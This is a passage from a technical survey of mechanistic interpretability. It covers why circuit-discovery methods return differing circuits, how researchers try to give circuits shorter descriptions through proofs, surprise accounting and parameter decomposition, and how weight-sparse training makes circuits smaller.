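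### How much depends on ablating to zero

The search for these circuits set everything outside the circuit to zero and required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. Both choices make it easier for different circuits to pass. Chen and colleagues also repeated two older methods on the indirect object task, varying the order of heads within each layer for ACDC and the random seed for Edge Pruning. The last column divides the number of edges found in every run by the number found in at least one run.

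| Method | Replacement value | What the circuit has to match | Average edges | Accuracy | Shared by all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Interchange | All output probabilities | 353 | 90.8% | 29% |
| ACDC | Zero | All output probabilities | 2,195 | 87.5% | 4% |
| Edge Pruning | Interchange | All output probabilities | 499 | 97.0% | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | Interchange | The right answer only | 320 | 98.7% | 5% |

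Switching to zero ablation reduced the shared fraction to about 5%, and so did dropping the requirement to match the model's probabilities. The circuits with an overlap of 4.1% came from a search that did both. Under zero ablation, a circuit also has to supply whatever is the same on every prompt, and there may be many ways to do that. The runs still disagreed under the stricter settings, where 71% of the edges were missing from at least one run, but the most striking results come from the most permissive test.

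### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also argue that large models should be expected to contain many circuits for the same task. They attribute this to superposition, because many edges write to the same vector and different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total. The proof has four steps:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output scores on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
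2. Divide the possible sums into small bins, so that any two circuits in the same bin have nearly the same effect.
3. If there are more circuits than bins, some bin must contain at least two. If a bin contains enough circuits, two of them must have few edges in common.
4. If the right answer's lead is more than twice as large as any change in the scores, the answer stays the same.

For example, a network with 40 edges has about 848 million possible circuits of 10 edges. If we measure one score on each of two prompts and divide each score's range into 1,000 intervals, there are a million bins, which hold 848 circuits each on average. With a third prompt there are a billion bins, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits share one. The argument works best when there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable results.

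The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that contributions add up linearly even when nearly all the edges are gone. A more basic limitation is that two circuits in the same bin match each other but could both be far from the full model. The proof rules this out by assuming that the pruned circuits' scores stay close to the model's. It makes it plausible that a faithful circuit has alternatives, but it doesn't prove that small faithful circuits exist.

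### Backup heads are a different kind of redundancy

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small have little effect until researchers ablate the main name movers, and then the backups take over. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite other work on similar behaviour, known as the hydra effect, in which the remaining heads contribute more after important ones are ablated. Because of this self-repair, what a model can do after ablation doesn't show which route it used before.

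Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because they are "already present and active during standard model operation". Running a circuit by itself can't establish this, since switching off 96% of the edges also damages the model and could activate backups.

Removing the first circuit from the full model is a more informative test. This leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, so the model should still do the task if the second circuit is an independent alternative. Accuracy instead fell to 46%, so the two circuits do not behave like spare copies of the same mechanism. The 96 edges they share may be responsible for the drop, because removing only the three edges described above does even more damage.

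### Counting every circuit in a small network

Searches of large models can miss circuits, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), contained 85 different circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data.

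Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count values above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Both interpretations fit the neuron, although later neurons may rule one out. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

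Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 ways to map these two algorithms onto the network so that changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Each algorithm had at least one perfect mapping.

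The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity for each function, but the decrease levelled off after four functions.

These counts include circuits that contain smaller working circuits, so they overstate the number of minimal ones. However, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also question whether a difference of one node should decide between two completely different explanations. They suggest that having several working explanations may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

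### Variation caused by the data

In large models, two searches can also find different circuits because neither used enough prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's effect varied between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often close to half the average effect with real ablations, and often larger than the average with EAP's gradient estimates.

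They then repeated circuit searches on different versions of the data. When they resampled the same prompts with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56, as mentioned earlier. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72 of them. The average overlap was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

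Much of this variation is between poor circuits, so it is weak evidence about whether a model has several good ones. On average, the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts. For the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the search returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all of which disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, in which several explanations would fit even with unlimited data.

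Better estimates seem to help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a method called CEAP on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as those of EAP-IG and about as faithful. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a search that mixes templates may return a different mix of them each time.

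Different circuits sometimes reflect real differences in how the model handles its inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, and ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by their importance for each type. The rankings fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect a sum. Switching the order also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

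### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues designed a test to tell real differences from apparent ones. They drew the words for their copying task from four frequency ranges in the training data, plus a mixed sample. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

Repeated searches within the same word-frequency range found circuits that overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.79 on average, depending on the model. Circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped almost as much, by 0.37 to 0.76 on average, so most of the disagreement between them did not come from word frequency. Their limited overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

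Circuits from the same frequency range also kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy on each other's data. Results were less even between ranges. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right 92% of the time on common words, but circuits for common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. This could be because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

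To test whether the edges themselves were specialised, the researchers took those that the search had selected for only one frequency range and added them to the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that range and by 0.73 on the others, so edges that looked specialised helped with words of any frequency.

The edges common to all five conditions do not make a good circuit by themselves. In every model but the smallest, keeping the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The six-part network shows why keeping only the common parts can fail. Its two circuits share only A, which scores zero alone because it also needs either B or both C and D.

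Two further results suggest that the circuits share a mechanism as well as giving the same answers. In most of the models, the edges the circuits share involve an unusually large proportion of the heads known to perform copying. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity on one frequency range with its activity on another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. They also trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests correctly detected the difference.

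These findings apply to a simple copying task and, with fewer tests, to subject-verb agreement. The searches ignored token positions and treated each head and each MLP layer as a single component, so they could have missed finer differences.

### Weighing the explanations

Two circuits can differ because the model has several ways to do the task, because the search or the test is too loose, or because both are versions of one mechanism. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same pair.

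| Explanation | Evidence so far | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has several routes | Exhaustive counts in the XOR network, and backup heads in GPT-2 small | Remove one circuit and see whether the model still does the task through the other |
| The search or test is too loose | Much lower overlap with zero ablation or when only the right answer counts | Use more prompts and a stricter faithfulness test, and see whether the overlap rises |
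| Both circuits are versions of one mechanism | Edges selected for only one range of word frequency that help almost as much on the others | Compare the circuits' mistakes on new prompts, and exchange activations between them |

The loose test probably explains much of the difference between the two indirect object circuits, which overlap by 4.1%. Removing either one causes damage, which is also evidence against their being two independent routes. It is less clear whether they share a mechanism, because two circuits could use different shortcuts and still reach perfect accuracy on the same kind of prompt. The pronoun circuits that Drori found with 100 random seeds show how easily this can happen.

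### Reporting a family of circuits

A researcher is justified in calling a circuit "the minimal circuit" only after ruling out the alternatives. Several circuits may share the smallest possible size, and even a unique smallest circuit can leave out parts that help produce the behaviour. In the six-part network, A and B form the only working circuit of two parts. Someone who knew only that circuit might try to stop the behaviour by deleting B, but the score would stay at 4 because C and D do the same job.

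It is more accurate to call a result "a minimal circuit" under a stated test, and to describe the family it belongs to. For the example, a full description would be "A, together with either B or both C and D". Large models rarely allow such a neat summary, but researchers can report:

- how many searches they ran, what they changed each time, and whether they penalised overlap;
- how faithful each circuit is, so that differences among poor circuits don't look like alternatives;
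- the average and the lowest overlap, alongside the overlap expected by chance and from changing only the seed;
- how often each edge appears, and how well the circuit performs with only the edges found in every run or in most runs;
- how each circuit performs on the prompts used to find the others, and on new prompts where possible shortcuts would give different answers;
- what happens to the full model when they remove each circuit, and when they remove only the edges that the circuits share.

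## Trying to give the circuit a shorter description

Pruning identifies the parts that matter for a behaviour, but not what they do. Naming the indirect object circuit's 26 heads, out of the 144 in GPT-2 small, takes about 95 bits. That list omits the heads' roughly 5.1 million weights, which take up some 82 million bits at 16 bits each.

A shorter description doesn't have to reproduce the weights, only the behaviour. But any description can be made very short if it is allowed to be wrong, so its length has to be counted together with its errors:

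total length = bits to state the description + bits to correct its mistakes.

Suppose we want to record which of the two names GPT-2 small gives the higher probability in each of the 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated. Without a description, this takes 100,000 bits, one per sentence. The three-step procedure (find the names, remove any repeated name, output the one that remains) picks the same name as the model 99.3% of the time. Writing the procedure as plain text takes under 1,000 bits, and listing the 700 exceptions takes about 6,000, so the total is below 7,000.

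The procedure doesn't predict the size of the model's preference, and it gives no prediction for passages that mention both names twice. A description's length therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers, which outputs it predicts and how much error it allows.

### Replacing a matrix with one number

The most direct way to shorten a description is to replace a part with something simpler that does nearly the same job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

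The head's attention to a number could depend on that number and on the last number in the sequence, so a full description needs a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention scores. Any such table is a sum of rank-one tables, each a column of 64 numbers multiplied by a row of 64. Here the largest rank-one table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so its 128 numbers describe nearly the whole table. The column is almost constant and the row rises steadily, so a single number gives a good summary. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by one.

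Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each step up multiplies the weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 20, 20, 21, the 21 gets 3.4 units of attention and the three 20s get 3 in total, so the head still copies 21 most strongly. The short description explains why the model works in this hard case and predicts trouble if the factor fell below 3.

### What a short description can guarantee

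Gross and colleagues used their descriptions to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Each proof is a computation that uses the worst possible value for anything the description leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this method as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If the largest number beats each smaller number separately, it also beats any mixture of them, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs check only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the third.

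| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are right 99.9% of the time, so the lower figures come from what the proofs leave out. Small errors can grow quickly in a proof that uses worst-case bounds. Suppose an error of 0.1 passes through a matrix that multiplies one direction by 100 and leaves the others unchanged. If the error lies in one of the other directions, it stays at 0.1. But if the proof doesn't track the error's direction, its bound on the error has to be 10, or 1,000 after a second such matrix.

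When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, instead of simplifying their product, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that the errors have no pattern unless someone has found one. For the same models, these gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but an undiscovered pattern can make the estimates wrong.

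### A formula for 512 neurons

MLP layers are harder to shorten than attention scores. If a network only multiplies its input by several matrices of the same size in turn, one matrix can replace them all. A ReLU between the matrices prevents this, so the description has to include every matrix unless someone finds another pattern.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found one in transformers trained to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but they knew what the layer did only from running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that nearly all of its 512 neurons respond mainly to a wave of one frequency, and that the model they studied most closely uses only four frequencies. Apart from some scaling, a neuron with frequency k and phase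 φ adds this amount to the score of answer c:

ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ).

The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, with φ running from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the correct answer, so one formula and four frequencies replace most of the detail in the layer.

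The rectangles actually differ from the exact area by 3–5%. The best limit on this difference that Yip and colleagues could prove without running every input was 48–70%, which is much higher because the proof has to assume the worst case. In 100 of 151 trained models, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the formula requires.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

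A description can also state what the parts achieve together, as the three-step procedure does. Different algorithms can give the same answers, so researchers check whether the network's internal steps match the algorithm's. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did this by changing the same step in both and comparing the results.

Suppose we claim that a group of heads stores the repeated name. We run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but replace the outputs of those heads with their values from the same sentence ending "Mary gave a drink to". In the algorithm, we make the equivalent change by setting only the repeated name to Mary, which changes the answer to "John". The claim passes if the network's answer also changes to "John". Over many pairs of prompts, the score is the proportion of swaps after which the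 network and the algorithm agree.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, the strict test mentioned earlier, in 2022. It makes swaps that should make no difference if the description is correct. For example, if the heads store only the repeated name, their output on a prompt that repeats John can be replaced with their output on any other prompt that repeats John. The test makes all the swaps the description allows at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains. A large drop means the description has left out something the model uses, such as the position of the name.

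An algorithm that passes such a test may not be the only correct description, since two algorithms fitted the small XOR network. The mapping from steps to parts also adds to the description's length. Specifying which of GPT-2 small's heads performs a step takes about 7 bits, but if the step corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, specifying that direction takes 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits.

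### Changing the units

A circuit's description can be long when its units are neurons, because one neuron may have several unrelated functions and one function may be spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders address this by learning a large dictionary of features and rewriting each activation as a sum of a few of them. Marks and colleagues used such features to find their 67-feature circuit for telling professors from nurses.

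The circuit may be short, but it is described using a dictionary that is large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B that are eight times as wide as the activations they describe. Each has 32,768 features, and giving every feature one vector for reading and one for writing takes about 268 million numbers. The MLP layer whose output such a dictionary describes has only 176 million weights. The dictionary's size is easier to justify if many circuits share it. The dictionary also leaves an error term for whatever its features fail to reproduce.

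The paper found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as small as those made of learned features. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the layer's output, where the neurons' signals are mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution score closed the remaining gap with learned features.

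Listing the connections takes more space, since circuits that started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The groups are a readable summary of the main steps, but they omit more than nine tenths of the neurons.

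### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines the network's mechanisms as the set of parts that gives the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. Its method took too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) needed less computation and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. The 2026 version, which adds the adversary discussed earlier, was the first to decompose a full language model, which had 67 million parameters.

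In that model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that an average token uses 205 of about 10,000 active parts. Naming those 205 takes roughly 1,400 bits. But each part consists of two vectors with a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so describing all the parts takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The decomposition therefore shortens the description of each prediction, but not necessarily of the whole model.

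The new units can combine work that was spread over several heads. For example, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights make several heads in the same layer attend to recent words. Removing that query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the others had little effect. Circuits can also share parts. The circuit for "The princess lost" has 150 parts and the one for "The prince lost" has 160, but 95 are in both, so describing the two together takes 215 parts instead of 310.

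Many different decompositions can fit the same weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each part to activation features that it reads or writes. They applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, and used it to recover mechanisms behind the indirect object circuit.

### Counting surprise in very small models

ARC has proposed a measure called surprise accounting, which can compare very different kinds of explanation in bits. It adds the number of bits an explanation takes from the network to the number needed for whatever is still surprising given the explanation.

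ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. The two halves of the circuit read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. There are 256 possible input combinations, so without an explanation the constant output amounts to 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the final gate is OR instead of AND takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Comparing the two halves gate by gate takes 22 more bits and shows that they always output opposite values. One half is therefore always TRUE, which makes the OR gate always output TRUE and leaves no surprise.

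| Explanation | Bits looked up | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| One half is the opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

These totals depend on which alternatives count as possible. The final gate takes one bit to specify if AND was the only alternative, but four if it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates.

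ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard this is. The most closely studied models process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
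|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | More than 99.99% | Complete, at about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

The explanation of the smallest model correctly predicts its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The model's 10 weights would take 320 bits to store at 32 bits each.

In the 432-parameter model, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained model. But the description doesn't fully explain how the trained model works. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the description doesn't predict the model's accuracy or explain why it fails when it does.

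In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still describes such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". He proposes the easier target of estimating a model's loss from its weights at least as accurately as one could by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

### Why circuits resist compression

Superposition explains some of the difficulty. The models that find the largest of four numbers have to carry 64 different numbers through a vector with only 32 entries. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the copying step that does this, partly because they didn't understand how it works. If superposition were the main obstacle, better units should make circuits much shorter, but learned features gave circuits about as large as neurons did. The circuit for one pronoun still had 150 parameter parts, even though these are designed to separate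 mechanisms in superposition. The units may still be imperfect, since one part that helps carry the information that "princess" is female also responds to scientific text.

Redundancy makes a circuit larger without necessarily making its description longer. The 512 neurons in the modular addition model do nearly the same job, so one formula covers them. Copies that differ slightly are harder to describe. The indirect object circuit's three name movers and eight backup heads can be described in one sentence as heads that copy names, but predicting which backups take over after a removal requires details about each of them.

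Interactions may matter more. If the effects of 26 heads simply added up, 26 numbers would describe them. If pairs of heads also interact, there are 325 pairs to consider, and 2,600 groups of three. ARC explained its 10-parameter model by dividing the inputs into regions in which the network is linear and checking them one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so in a deeper network this explanation would soon be longer than the list of weights. That is the worst case, however, and Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the parts they found interact more simply than they might. (The next section covers direct measurements of interactions between pairs.)

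There is good evidence that much of a model's accuracy depends on many small corrections. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their language model with only the parts marked as necessary for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the short description misses most of what the model learned after that. Even with all the parts switched on, leaving out the small remainder that the decomposition didn't capture made the model perform only as well as the original had after 82% of its training.

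Small corrections to a circuit's main formula can have short descriptions too. In the modular addition models, the main formula includes the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which makes all the scores nearly zero for some pairs of numbers. A formula with this factor explained 86% of the variation in the model's scores, and one without it explained 98%. In a separate investigation, Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer where the main wave is too weak.

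Finally, some behaviours depend on lists of facts. No rule gives the capital of a US state from the state's name. Even given both lists of 50 names, specifying which capital belongs to which state takes log₂(50!), or about 214 bits. A description of the behaviour must be at least that long, but 214 bits is tiny compared with the number of weights in a circuit. The rest of the behaviour can still be general. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

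Rules can also contain unstated facts. The three-step procedure for the indirect object task starts by finding the names, which requires knowing which words are names. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation when nothing with a lower total exists, so the aim is to separate the table from the rule that uses it.

### No short description, or none found yet

A shorter description of a circuit may exist even if researchers fail to find one. For example, the MLP layer in the modular addition models seemed to need a full table of inputs and outputs until Yip and colleagues found a formula for it.

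It is easy to prove that most long strings of bits have no short description. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are more than 10 bits shorter than a string of n bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened that much. It is harder to prove that a particular string has no short description. No program can calculate the length of the shortest description of every string, and any fixed set of axioms can prove such minimum lengths only up to some limit. Even a string that looks random can have a short description. For example, a short program generates all the digits of π.

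Trained weights aren't random strings either. The MLP layer in the modular addition model has 131,072 weights, but the training script and its random seed can recreate them on the same hardware. That is a short description of the weights, but it doesn't explain how the model adds. This is a good reason to count the computation a description needs as well as its length, as Gross and colleagues do. Counting computation doesn't make it easier to prove that compression is impossible, because ruling out every short and fast description is like proving that no faster algorithm exists for a problem.

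Researchers can sometimes rule out a low-rank description of a matrix, because a standard calculation gives the smallest error that any approximation of a given rank can achieve. But a matrix with no good low-rank approximation may still be simple. For example, "copy the input" exactly describes the 64 × 64 matrix that returns its input unchanged, even though a rank-63 approximation of that matrix loses one direction completely.

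Under ARC's accounting, researchers can stop searching once the total surprise has fallen to roughly the number of bits that training put into the weights, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. In the logic circuit, for example, ARC built one half at random and made the other half its opposite, so the 23-bit explanation uses all the structure that ARC put in. Nobody has an explanation that close to the limit for a language model. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding one as a search problem in which each candidate would be easy to score, if researchers can first agree on a formal definition of an explanation.

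## Retraining the model so that its circuits shrink

Pruning a circuit or shortening its description does not change the model. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but does not favour small circuits. To get smaller circuits, researchers can train a new model under a constraint that makes them more likely, or adjust an existing model until one behaviour needs fewer parts.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

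Gao and colleagues trained new models, weight-sparse transformers, to predict Python code that larger language models had written. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

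Most of these models have 2,048 residual channels. A neuron in an ordinary model of that width reads from all of them, but a neuron in a sparse model may have only a handful of connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For example, it has to write "in" after the variable in a "for" loop but a colon after the condition of a "while" loop. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They averaged the number of edges over the tasks. The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier is between this average and that of a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well.

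### How the quote-closing circuit finds the quote

The 12-node circuit for closing a string is small enough that Gao and colleagues could draw all of it. A detector neuron is active on any opening quote, a classifier neuron indicates the quote's type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The head finds the quote by comparing a constant query with the detector's signal at every earlier position.

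Suppose the detector gives 1 on the opening quote and 0 on 20 other tokens, and the query multiplies this by 8. Before normalization, the quote then has a weight of e⁸, or about 2,981, and each other token has a weight of 1. The head therefore gives the quote 99.3% of its attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace a circuit like this from the weights, without prompts for the task. But some of this circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the labels "detector" and "classifier" fully describe them only on this task.

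### Merging redundant nodes

Pruning alone did not produce the bracket-counting circuit shown in the diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Two successive attention layers write nearly the same measure of nesting depth to the same channel, and the later one seems to amplify the earlier one. Gao and colleagues removed the later layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier layer's to compensate. If the layers had written 1 and 0.5, this would mean multiplying the first by 1.5.

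They checked that the later layer was redundant by replacing its output to that channel with a linear function of the earlier layer's output. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for setting the output to zero, so the replacement is good but not exact. They also removed a final MLP layer and rescaled its input to compensate.

The simplified diagram omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. Even the six channels that remain have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without prompts for the task, so sparse weights do not make every circuit as easy to follow as the one for quotes.

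### How much of the reduction comes from counting edges

In these models an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so setting weights to zero lowers the edge count even if the circuit needs just as many nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in vision transformers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights after training, fine-tuned the models to recover accuracy, and compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's at 70% removal and 9 times fewer at 90%, but slightly more nodes. When the dense model's circuits contained 15% of all nodes, the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

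Some of the 16-fold reduction could have the same cause, but probably not all of it. Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes, and sparse models still had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Zhang's models also learned with all their weights and had weights removed afterwards, whereas Gao and colleagues' models had to organise their computation around the missing weights during training.

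Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, offer evidence that doesn't depend on circuit size. They set one MLP weight to zero at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where the predictions changed. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if keeping the weight active only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and keeping it active only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that passed reliably, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, which is also dense. These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most weights in the sparse models had no rule that passed reliably.

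### The cost of sparse weights

For a given total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues could not scale this approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

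Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 does this about 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, but weights scattered among zeros don't benefit from that speed. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the inefficiency "terrible" but defends the method as a straightforward way to make sure that interactions between parts really are sparse. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way, but they hope to build a fully interpretable model of roughly GPT-3's ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still lists unstable training and scalability as the method's main limitations.

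Training can also limit activations instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. The model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction. The median circuit size was 12 neurons. Each size is for a single prompt and includes only MLP neurons, so these sizes aren't comparable with those for Gao and colleagues' tasks.

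### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model trained from scratch may not work like the dense models people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. Training requires these translations to be accurate. It also requires hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, to predict what the dense model predicts. If each model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, the two can be mixed in 256 ways, but training covers only the hybrids with a single switch.

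Gao and colleagues then gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quote were single, and used the bridge to make the equivalent change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, showed a weaker effect.

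These results show that researchers can use a bridge to find a change in the dense model that has the intended effect. The dense model may still store the quote type differently, since a change along a chosen direction can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Gao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

### Making attention sparse in an existing model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from trained models and reduced the number of token positions that each head reads from. An ordinary head gives every earlier token at least a little attention. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each link between two positions, which opens with probability σ(q · k), where q is the query at the reading position, k is the key at the position it reads, and σ is the sigmoid function. A closed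 gate blocks the link completely. Training solves

minimise the expected number of open links, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ,

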